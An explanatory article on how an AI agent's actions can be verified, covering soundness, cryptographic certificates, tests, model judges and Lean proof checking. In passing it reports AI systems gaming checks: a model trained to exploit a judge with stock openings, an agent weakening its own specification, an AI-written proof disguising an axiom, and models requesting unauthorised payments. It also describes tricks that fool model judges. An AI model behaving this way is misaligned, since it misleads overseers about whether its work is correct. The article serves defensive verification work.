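# Verifying that an AI agent's actions are correct: proofs, and when weaker forms of trust are enough

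## What it means to accept an agent's action as correct

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It may send messages, run code, place orders or move money. Verifying an agent's action means checking that it is right before its consequences affect anyone. Engineers can attach a mathematical proof to the action, run the agent on special hardware, let outsiders dispute the result, audit a random sample, or rely on the agent's past record. These methods differ greatly in cost and in how much the user must still take on trust. Each ends in a decision to accept or reject the action, and "accept" can mean several different things.

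### The invoice

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its bills. A supplier sends an invoice for $4,800. The agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order and proposes paying that amount to the supplier's bank account. The company's payment system must accept or reject the proposal.

An agent's accuracy is an average over many inputs, and Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that it gives no guarantee about any one of them. An agent that handles 99 invoices in 100 correctly may still be wrong about this one, and a fraudster will look for the kind of invoice the agent gets wrong. So the company writes an acceptance condition, a checkable statement the payment must satisfy: the amount matches the purchase order, the warehouse has recorded the delivery, the bank account is on the approved list, and nobody has already paid the invoice.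 Then it asks for evidence that this particular payment meets the condition.

The prover, here the agent or a separate program working on its behalf, supplies the evidence. The payment system is the verifier, which checks the evidence and accepts or rejects it without trusting the prover. Checking has to take less work than the original task, since otherwise the verifier could do the task itself.

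Amit and colleagues define the two properties that a verifier V needs. Let x be the invoice together with the company's records, y the proposed payment, and F*(x) the correct payment.

- Soundness: for every prover, and for every x and y with y ≠ F*(x), V accepts with probability at most s.
- Completeness: there is an honest prover with which, for every x, V accepts F*(x) with probability 1.

The soundness error, s, is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a system that rejects every payment is perfectly sound and one that accepts every payment is perfectly complete. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one whose designer has read the verifier's code. Completeness requires only that some honest prover can succeed, and the company's agent may not be that prover. Amit and colleagues therefore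 also measure β, the probability over ordinary inputs that a given model produces an answer and convinces V of it. Such a model must be correct with probability at least β − s. If β is 0.97 and s is one in a million, about three invoices in a hundred go to a clerk, and a wrong payment is almost never accepted.

The soundness error applies to each attempt, though. Someone who can resubmit a bad invoice a thousand times, with fresh random checks each time, may be up to a thousand times as likely to get it accepted.

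None of this helps if the verifier is broken. The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for an acceptance to mean anything. For the invoice, it includes the checking software and the machine it runs on, the purchase-order database, the clerk who records deliveries, and any mathematical assumption behind the evidence. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes signed records of what agents do. It separates the cryptographic assumptions (nobody can forge a signature) from those about the deployment (every real effect shows up in the log). Its security bound includes explicit failure probabilities for the log, for undeclared inputs and for the clock, and Rhodes and Kang concede that the guarantee is no stronger than the controls behind those numbers. More papers should do this, because a soundness error of 2^−128 gives little assurance if three people share the password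 to the supplier list.

### What "accept" implies

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents that transact on blockchains, put the soundness requirement in one line:

V(t, π) = accept ⟹ output(t) = claimed(t)

Here t is the transaction, which is the action in the form the system would carry out, such as an instruction to move $4,800 to a certain account. The symbol π is the evidence that comes with it, and V takes both and returns accept or reject. The term claimed(t) is the result the prover attaches to the transaction, and output(t) is the result the underlying computation actually gives. The arrow means "implies" in one direction only, so a rejection does not show that the claim was false.

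What an acceptance establishes depends on which computation "output" refers to. If it is "run this model on this invoice", an acceptance establishes what the model answered. If it is "compare the payment with the order, the delivery record and the supplier list", an acceptance establishes that the payment meets the condition. The formula is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show whether anyone chose the right computation. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) notes that soundness covers the encoded statement but not whether that statement matches what the user intended. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, acknowledges the same limit in a scheme where agents attach cryptographic certificates to their actions. The scheme is related to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a checkable proof of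 its safety.

Xia and colleagues allow π to be a cryptographic proof, a fraud proof that a challenger can bring during a waiting period, a statement signed by a piece of hardware, or a "null proof", which is no evidence at all. With a null proof, the only reason to believe the right-hand side of the formula is that the agent is usually right. The other three give better reasons, which are quite different from one another.

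### Exact, computational, incentive-based and manufacturer-based soundness

Exact soundness means that if a claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept it. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a program for checking system designs against logical formulas, gives this definition for a verifier that uses no randomness. Checking that twelve items at $400 come to $4,800 is exact in this sense. A verifier that relies on random tests has a small probability of accepting a false claim, but its guarantee can still hold against provers with unlimited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call this statistical soundness. Repeating the test reduces the error quickly, since a false claim that passes one test half the time passes σ independent tests with probability 2^−σ.

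Many practical cryptographic proofs offer a weaker guarantee called computational soundness, which holds only against provers with limited computing power. A false claim may have a proof that the verifier would accept, but finding it should take infeasibly long. This guarantee depends on conjectures about which problems are hard, so a better algorithm can weaken it years after a system is deployed.

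A fraud proof depends on incentives. The payment system accepts the agent's result provisionally, and Xia and colleagues explicitly assume that at least one honest challenger is active within the dispute window. The agent's submission alone does not rule out an error. If checking a $4,800 payment costs more than a challenger can earn by catching an error, perhaps nobody will check, and a false claim will stand.

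With hardware attestation, the processor signs a statement of which program it is running. Soundness depends on both the manufacturer's honesty and the chip's security, because an honest manufacturer can still sell a vulnerable chip. Xia and colleagues mention side-channel attacks on Intel's SGX processors, which extract secrets from indirect signals such as timing. The weaker kinds of soundness remain in use because they require fewer resources, so designers sort actions into tiers of trust.

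A company that asks a second language model to review the first one's payments has none of these guarantees. *Trust but Verify* (2026) observes that a model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones, which would violate both completeness and soundness. The paper therefore doesn't claim formal soundness, and tests whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests asking whether a scheme's guarantee bounds false acceptance for every strategy a prover might use, or only the average error over some set of tasks. A bound on average error may not protect the company from fraud, because fraudsters don't send typical invoices.

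### Three claims under one word

Calling an agent's action "verified" may mean that the result meets a stated condition, that a named model produced the result, or that someone entitled to authorise the action did so. These three claims are independent, and exactly one of them is true in each row below.

| The claim that holds | What happened with the invoice |
| --- | --- |
| The payment meets the condition | The hosting firm has quietly swapped in a cheaper model. It proposes the correct $4,800, but the agent's limit is $2,000 and nobody has approved more. |
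| The named model produced the payment | The agreed model runs exactly as specified, misreads the total and proposes $48,000, far above its limit. |
| The right people authorised the payment | A swapped-in model proposes paying for goods that never arrived. Two managers with the authority to approve it sign. |

The second row can mislead readers because "proof of inference" sounds like a proof that the output is right. It is a cryptographic proof that a given model gave a given output, and the formal definitions don't require that output to be right. *VET Your Agent* (2025) calls a scheme sound if no efficient adversary can, except with negligible probability, get an inauthentic output accepted, meaning one that the agent did not produce. Under this definition, a scheme should accept a mistake that the agent did produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*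 (2026) defines a check that the model's output on a query is y, then relaxes it so that outputs close enough to the model's own distribution may also pass.

Authorisation needs its own check. Xia and colleagues use a separate function that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the system, and returns allow or deny. This function handles spending limits and expired permissions. Similarly, Rhodes and Kang point out that a processor can accurately attest to the code it runs while that code takes a series of actions that nobody authorised.

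*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite failure. Its example, much like the invoice, is a $100 reimbursement that the authoritative records show as unapproved. If the policy requires signatures from two of three officials, an attacker must control two of them to produce a valid authorisation. The signatures will then be genuine, but the claim they support will be false. In a test with one model, Llama 4 Maverick, false claims with valid signatures from compromised signers could pass the payment tool's check.

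The same study gives a reason to keep the check outside the model. When the authorisation was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The tool, which checked authorisations with ordinary deterministic code, carried out none of these requests, but this follows from its design and is not a new discovery. An earlier part of the work has a more informative result. Messages with authenticated, delegated authority increased how often Claude chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the underlying claim was false, and by about the same amount when it was true. The credentials therefore made the model more willing to act without making it better at telling true claims from false ones.

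### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Changing one digit of an invoice produces a completely different-looking hash, and it should be infeasible to find two documents with the same hash. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) puts a hash of an agent's complete set of tools into its certificate. If the agent later acquires a web browser, the hash of its tools no longer matches the one in the certificate, and the agent loses access.

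A digital signature is a string that ties a message to a secret key. Only the key's holder can make it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Gabbay stresses that a signature establishes where a message came from but cannot show that the action in it meets a condition. It can't identify the model either, since a host that holds the agent's key can sign the output of any model.

A commitment is a short value, computed from hidden data, that makes any later change to the data detectable. The company might publish a commitment to a purchase order now and reveal the order at the audit. A simple way to make a commitment is to hash the data together with a random string. Without the random string, an outsider could find a hidden amount by hashing every likely amount until one matched.

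A Merkle tree extends this to long lists. The company hashes every invoice, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. The root commits the company to the whole list. To show that one invoice is on the list, the prover supplies that invoice and the neighbouring hash at each level, or twenty hashes for a million invoices. Chen and colleagues state the security property, called binding, that no efficient adversary can open the same position to two different values, except with negligible probability.

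### Where the idea comes from

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the original pairing of a weak verifier with a strong, untrusted prover. Computer scientists already had a good model of proofs written down in a book. The new model was meant to capture proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners may ask questions. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss random coins but must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the statement being proved.

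One example from Goldwasser and colleagues concerns squares in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by some number m matters. Modulo 7, 1, 2 and 4 are squares, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. For a large m with unknown factors, nobody had an efficient way to tell which numbers are squares. Suppose a prover claims that x is not a square. The verifier picks a random number r and tosses a coin. It sends r² on heads and x·r² on tails, and the prover must work out which way the coin fell. If the claim is true, only r² is a square, and a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the claim is false, both messages are random squares, so even a powerful prover can only guess and is right half the time. After twenty rounds, a false claim survives with a probability of about one in a million. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, only, in their words, "the randomness of its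 own coin tosses".

Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. The *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, presents this result alongside argument systems, a variant whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Work that began with Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali used this weaker soundness to make checking take very little computation, and systems descended from it are now widely used. A single certificate suits a payment system better than a back-and-forth exchange, and designers can often produce one by deriving the verifier's random challenges from a hash of the prover's messages.

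Chen and colleagues explain why these results do not carry over directly to AI. The classical theorems assume that the computation has a complete mathematical description, but many AI tasks rely on sources that cannot be described this way, such as human judgement or the web. The theory treats such a source as an "oracle", a black box that answers questions, and no interactive proof can efficiently handle every computation that uses one. Chen and colleagues avoid this limit for computations whose result holds even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for these computations, the verifier checks on the order of 1/ε answers instead of all of them. The invoice is an easier problem because the payment system can look up the one delivery record itself. But if the clerk recorded a delivery that never happened, the proof will still be valid and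 the company will pay the invoice anyway.

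## Writing down the condition an action must meet

A manager may tell an agent to "pay genuine invoices", but no payment system can check that instruction as stated. An invoice is genuine if the supplier exists, somebody ordered and received the goods, the company agreed to the price, and the bill has not already been paid. A programmer can turn most of these conditions into comparisons between records, like the four checks on the $4,800 invoice. These comparisons only test what the database contains, which can be misleading. The delivery log may record a shipment of empty boxes, and the approved list may include a supplier whose email account a thief now controls. The manager may also intend the agent to pay only for goods the company needed, but programmers leave that condition out because no table records it.

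The acceptance condition that remains is narrower than the intention, but a machine can evaluate it the same way every time, and people can read and argue about it before any money moves.

### From a policy to a polynomial

Gabbay's certificates, proposed in June 2026, start from a condition written in first-order logic, a formal language built from equalities, "and", "or" and "for every". Cryptographic proof systems work on algebra, so the method then translates the formula into a polynomial, an expression made by adding and multiplying numbers and variables. The polynomial equals zero when the formula holds and is positive otherwise.

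| Formula | Polynomial |
| --- | --- |
| a = b | (a − b)² |
| A and B | the polynomial for A plus the polynomial for B |
| A or B | the polynomial for A times the polynomial for B |
| A holds for every entry in a table | the sum of A's polynomial over all the entries |
| every value in a row is above (or below) a limit | 0 if so, 1 if not |

None of these expressions can be negative, so a sum of them is zero only if every term is zero, which makes addition work as "and". A product is zero if at least one factor is zero, so multiplication works as "or".

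Suppose the company has two approved suppliers, numbers 17 and 42, and an invoice has two lines, l₁ and l₂. The payee p must be one of the two suppliers, and the total t must equal the sum of the lines. The table turns this into

(p − 17)²(p − 42)² + (t − l₁ − l₂)² = 0

For payee 42 and lines of $180 and $120, a payment of $300 gives 0, so the system can accept it. A payment of $310 gives 10², or 100. A payment of $300 to supplier 18 gives 1² × 24², or 576.

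The squares prevent two errors from cancelling out. Without them, a payment of $324 to supplier 18 would give −24 for the wrong payee and +24 for the wrong total, which add up to zero. This works for ordinary whole numbers, but many proof systems calculate modulo a prime, where a sum of squares can wrap round to zero (modulo 5, 1² + 2² = 0). Zinc, one of the proof systems the paper suggests, can work with integers. Gabbay chose the sum of squares for ease of explanation and expects a practical compiler to use other encodings.

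A policy with a loop needs more than one equation. Gabbay's method writes the whole computation into a table and gives each step a pointer to the earlier step it depends on. To certify that 2² = 4, for instance, the table must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with pointers linking them. A table with only 2² = 4 fails, even though that entry is true, because the steps leading to it are missing.

### The certificate

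A payment system that already holds all four numbers from the small example should simply do the arithmetic. A certificate becomes useful when the computation is long, or when some of the data is private, such as a supplier's contract prices. Gabbay's certificate has six fields:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π)

| Field | Contents in the invoice case |
| --- | --- |
| policyID | which formula applies, and which version of the compiler translated it |
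| action | the proposed payment |
| pub | the public data needed to check it, such as the approved supplier numbers |
| vk | the approved verifier key, which the checking program uses for this condition |
| paramsHash | a hash identifying the approved settings of the proof system |
| π | the short cryptographic proof |

The company fixes the formula. A compiler then combines it with the payment details to produce an algebraic relation, R. The agent, or a separate prover, produces π, which is evidence that some private data w exists for which R(pub, w) = 0. The payment system checks π with the approved key and blocks the payment if the check fails. This check does not require repeating the computation or understanding how the agent works.

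If the two invoice lines are part of w and nothing ties them to the real invoice, a prover can justify a payment of $310 by choosing lines of $190 and $120, because the formula only requires that some w exists. The public data must therefore include a commitment to the real lines, made by someone other than the agent, and the formula must require that w match it.

Gabbay's paper is a proposal and gives no figures for the resources needed to produce such proofs. The certificate shows that the agent had permission to pay only if the formula includes a proof of authorisation.

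### The specification gap

The small formula has no term for "not already paid". If the agent pays supplier 42 the $300 on Monday and pays the same invoice again on Tuesday, the polynomial is zero both times, and both payments can carry valid certificates. Gabbay uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between the written condition and the requirements it should reflect, and argues that mathematics and cryptography cannot close it without governance and review.

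Having a model write the formula does not guarantee that it is right either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 in every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. An agent with permission to edit the specification can also weaken it until its own work passes.

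Two disputes over verified software from 2026 show where the gap appears in practice. The first concerns lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which programmers can also state theorems about their code and have a computer check the proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any input under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so the library's other theorems, about the compression format itself, matter as well.

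*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break the compression library. A Claude agent spent about 19 hours running fuzzers, which feed a program many odd or malformed inputs. In nearly 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two flaws elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed this code by making it request more memory than the machine had. The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. When n was close to the largest number the machine could represent, the sum wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved too little space and the program could write far past the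 end of it.

The developers could have prevented the first flaw by writing a condition for the archive code. No theorem about lean-zip would have exposed the second flaw, because it is in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base that the proofs assume works.

In the other case, the written condition was itself wrong. ML-KEM is a US standard for establishing encryption keys that should resist attack by quantum computers. The company Cryspen publishes libcrux, a library that includes ML-KEM, and uses proofs to link parts of the code to a formal specification, which is meant to restate the standard in mathematical form. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, written in February 2026 by a firm that audits cryptographic software, reports two errors in that specification. (CE Labs is the post's name for Cryspen.)

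The simpler error is in a rounding step. The standard takes a d-bit number y, computes 3329 × y ÷ 2^d, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers do this by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1664 instead, which is the right constant for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. With d = 11 and y = 0, both give 0, so Symbolic Software overstates the case by writing that the two disagree on every input. The second error is a missing transformation in the encryption step. The code that users run was correct in both places.

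A proof that the code matched this specification should have failed. Symbolic Software found that the build settings made the proof checker accept the linking proof without checking it, while the project's status page listed the module as verified.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the developers' side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), a response to earlier findings from Symbolic Software. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". By this account, the known bugs were in unverified parts such as wrappers and platform-specific code, libcrux was still a pre-release library, and its guarantees covered only the modules Cryspen had verified. The response came before the claims about specifications and does not answer them. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again, which is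 hard to reconcile with the build settings that Symbolic Software describes. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests on the general point that specifications can contain errors. Bhargavan reports that the team behind HACL*, an older verified library, twice found errors in its specifications and had to change both code and proofs.

In *Verification Theatre*, a longer paper from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen flaws in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The paper is not independent confirmation, since it comes from the same critic. But anyone can check the rounding error by putting in zero, which suggests that testing other acceptance conditions on cases with known answers would be an easy precaution. A company that ran its payment formula on last year's invoices, including the duplicates, would notice the missing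 term before an agent did.

### Tests in place of a formula

Nobody has a formula for "fix this bug" that covers every program. Developers instead write tests, which run the program on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite is an acceptance condition too, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought of.

Researchers have measured the consequences on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent submits a patch (a proposed change to the code), and the benchmark accepts it if it passes the project's tests. In one task, the code must give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a numeric password.

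*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. It first generated tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran, then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch the ones that passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.78%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

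Some of those rejections could be mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required details of one particular fix. When OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks, it found the same problem in tests that developers had written to check a specific change rather than to define what any correct solution must do.

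Other methods give somewhat lower figures. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong, extrapolating from a manual check of 30% of the patches that looked suspicious. *Probe to Generate* (2026) tested patches from ten leading agents and rejected 21 to 45 previously accepted patches per agent, or 329 in all. An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected 129 patches from the same agents, but both methods rejected only 14 of the same patches. Each method missed most of the patches the other rejected, so neither total is likely to include all the wrong patches.

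Human reviewers are stricter still. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. That adjustment was large, since the maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. They also rejected patches for poor style, so the rejection rate does not measure how many patches were wrong. The agents could not respond to comments, and the newest model in the study dates from late 2025.

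If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, passing them is even weaker evidence that the code is correct. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write both, notes that passing shows only that the new code agrees with its tests and that the tested older behaviour still works. An agent that has misunderstood the request can put the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

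The figures from Yu and colleagues and from the 2025 study are the share of accepted patches that were wrong. Soundness is about the chance that a wrong patch is accepted, and the two can differ widely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patches are right, and a test suite accepts all of those and half of the 100 wrong ones. Only about 5% of the accepted patches are wrong, but a wrong patch has a 50% chance of being accepted.

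### Another model as the judge

For a summary or a reply to a customer, even tests are hard to write, and developers often ask a second model to judge the first one's work. Mathematics problems with known answers offer a way to measure how well this works. Gupta and Joshi collect results from several studies, including these three:

| Checker | Test material | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
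| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A language model as verifier | MATH-500, a set of 500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| A program with fixed comparison rules | MATH-500 | none observed | 10.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | sets with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The model in the last row has a low error rate, but it also rejects two in five correct answers. The error rate was also measured on artificial mistakes, which may be easier to spot than the ones an agent makes.

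*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic checker with a small model judge on 400 responses. Whenever the two disagreed, the judge had accepted a response that the checker had not. The small judge gave credit for unfinished work. But when a more capable judge disagreed with the checker, the answer was usually correct and the checker had failed to parse it. The checker accepted no wrong answers in the sample, but its true error rate may not be zero. Zero errors in n trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 0.75%.

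Judges do worse when somebody looks for their weak points. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted responses with no content, such as a single colon or a stock opening phrase, in 80.6% of cases on average, and GPT-4o accepted them in 14.6%. Newer judges may resist these tricks, but the review also describes a judge that had trouble with ordinary wrong answers. Working without a reference answer, it correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one, because better models make more convincing mistakes. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they can make similar errors. The verdicts of nine leading models on the same work were worth about two independent votes.

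### Fifty tries

A rejected agent can usually try again. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, and an agent submits 50 bad answers whose chances of acceptance are independent. The judge rejects all of them with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

At the 33.6% rate in the table, five tries would give an 87% chance. An agent that keeps revising its work until the judge approves is, in effect, searching for the judge's mistakes, even if it has no intent to deceive.

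Real attempts are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the number. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, resubmitting that answer doesn't help. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, an attacker searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Two independent attempts would have reached 33%, so many of the tasks must have had tests that this attacker could not get past.

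But an agent that discovers a weakness can use it every time. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to win approval from a judge that was easily swayed by stock openings. By the end, 94.26% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". The judge's average error rate before training would not have predicted this.

High average accuracy therefore does not make a judge sound. A judge that is right about 98% of typical bad answers may always be wrong about one particular kind, and the prover chooses which kind to send.

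*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a procedure that limits the chance of accepting a false claim. The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and asks for one piece of evidence after another. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a check, as the reviewer actually carries it out, passes a false claim. Each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/q. The reviewer rejects the claim after a single failure and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ. A false claim then succeeds with probability at most δ, even if the prover adapts its answers along the way. If q is one half and δ is 1%, acceptance takes seven passes in a row, since the value must reach 100 and 2⁷ is 128.

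The limit q is hard to find because it must hold at every round, given everything the prover has seen so far. Nobody knows such a limit for a general-purpose model judge. *Trust but Verify* found that its model verifier was little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and repeating a check that weak adds almost nothing.

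A company that has only a judge can still cap the number of attempts. If it allows 50 and wants at most a 1% chance that a bad payment gets through, the judge's chance of wrongly accepting a bad payment must stay below 0.02% on each attempt. To confirm a rate that low by the 3/n rule, the company would have to test the judge on about 15,000 bad payments without one wrong acceptance, and those payments would have to resemble the ones the next fraudster sends.

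## Accepting a result by machine-checked proof

If the acceptance condition is a precise mathematical statement, the company can require a complete proof and have a small program check every step. As long as the trusted base works, the program will never accept a proof of a false statement, no matter how many attempts are made. The company therefore doesn't have to rely on a fallible judge or cap the number of attempts.

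### Proof-carrying code

The idea of sending software with a proof comes from work on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. A filter runs fastest inside the core of the operating system, but a faulty or hostile filter there could read any of the machine's memory. The usual remedy was to write filters in a restricted language and check each memory access as it happened, which was slow.

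*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how an operating system can verify that a packet filter obeys a safety policy. The system publishes the policy, for example that a filter may read only the packet and its own scratch memory. When a filter arrives, the system computes a logical formula from the filter's machine code. For instance, an instruction that loads data from address r + 8 adds the requirement that the filter may read that address. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy. The filter's author must attach a proof of the formula, and the system checks that proof before it runs the filter.

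The system derives the formula from the code it received, so a proof about some other program is useless. If someone tampers with the code, the formula changes and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. The system therefore doesn't have to check a signature or verify who wrote the filter.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) reports that checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per filter. The filters then ran with no further checks, ten times faster than equivalent ones in the standard restricted language. Producing the proofs was much harder, because a program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, and there is no general method for finding one. Necula doubted that the method would scale to realistic programs unless compilers could generate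 the proofs.

This division of labour suits AI agents because the agent does the long search once, and everyone who wants to use the result repeats only the quick check. However, the proof guarantees only that the result satisfies the policy, and a filter that discards every packet does so even though it is useless.

### Why "no attack exists" needs a certificate

Some answers are easy to check without a proof. If an agent reports an attack on a system, an engineer can try the attack and see whether it works. But if the agent reports that no attack exists, the engineer has nothing to try, and an agent that had overlooked an attack would submit the same report.

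Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, works through a small certificate for an answer of this kind. Suppose that x and y are each true or false, and that a successful attack would have to satisfy all four of these clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two variables, anyone can try all four combinations and see that each one breaks a clause. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The certificate makes trying them unnecessary by adding new clauses, each with a hint that lists the earlier clauses to use, in order.

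| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assume x is false. Clause 1 makes y true, and clause 2 is then false, so x must be true. |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false. |

The empty clause has no options, so nothing can satisfy it. Because it follows from the first four clauses, no attack can satisfy all four.

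The checker uses only the clauses named in the hints and never searches for others. If the hint for step 5 were "1, 3", the checker would assume x is false, get y from clause 1, and find that clause 3 is already true. It would then reject the certificate because it had reached no contradiction. An older format leaves out the hints, so the checker has to look for the useful clauses itself. Philipp points out that hints make a checker small enough for somebody to prove it correct.

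No known method gives a short certificate for every problem of this type. Many "no attack exists" results hold only up to some bound, such as a maximum number of steps.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean and other proof assistants handle much more general mathematics. In Lean, every statement is a type, in the programming sense, like "number" or "text", and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair (a proof of A, a proof of B) and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the function's output has the declared type.

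People and agents usually write short commands called tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps, instead of writing these expressions by hand. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, describes how Lean then translates the file into a much simpler core language. The proof kernel, a small type checker, checks the translated proof against the rules of that language. A tactic may have bugs or be written by an adversary, but according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, nobody has to trust tactics because whatever they produce must still pass the kernel's check.

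The kernel checks less than it may appear to. It works on the translated statement, so it doesn't check whether a symbol on the screen means what a reader would expect. It also accepts axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof. Lean programmers mark an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom that proves anything. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, notes that a proof consisting only of "sorry" would therefore pass a check by the kernel alone. Nor does the kernel check the machine code that Lean's compiler produces. Anyone who relies on a compiled program must also trust the compiler and the runtime, where the fuzzing of lean-zip found its memory bug.

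How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, another chapter of the Lean Language Reference, separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The blue double tick in the editor is normally enough for an honest proof, but the chapter recommends a tool called Comparator for one that may be malicious.

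### Comparator, step by step

Lean's *Comparator* takes two files. The challenge file holds the theorem, with "sorry" in place of a proof. The solution file, which the agent submits, holds the same theorem with a proof. Comparator accepts the solution only if it passes all of the following stages.

1. The company writes the challenge itself and makes sure that it can trust everything the file imports. This prevents the agent from choosing an easier theorem. The company must also avoid compiling the agent's file beforehand on the same machine, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, and that code could edit the challenge.
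2. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, an isolated area with tightly restricted permission to write files, and exports the result for checking outside it. Hostile code in the submission then cannot reach the program that gives the verdict.
3. Comparator tests whether the theorem is identical in both files, including every definition it depends on. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, show why the definitions matter. Their example file defines its own "sqrt", which returns its input unchanged, and then correctly proves that sqrt 4 = 4. A reader would take this for a false statement about square roots.
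4. Comparator lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the company has not permitted. Normally it permits only Lean's three standard ones. This catches "sorry" as well as invented axioms. Searching the text for the word "axiom" would not be enough, since one AI-written submission to a mathematics benchmark assembled the word from "ax" and "iom".
5. Comparator replays the whole solution through the kernel from the beginning. A Lean file can contain code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, and Xin and colleagues give a short file that installs a "proof" of a contradiction this way. The replay finds it.

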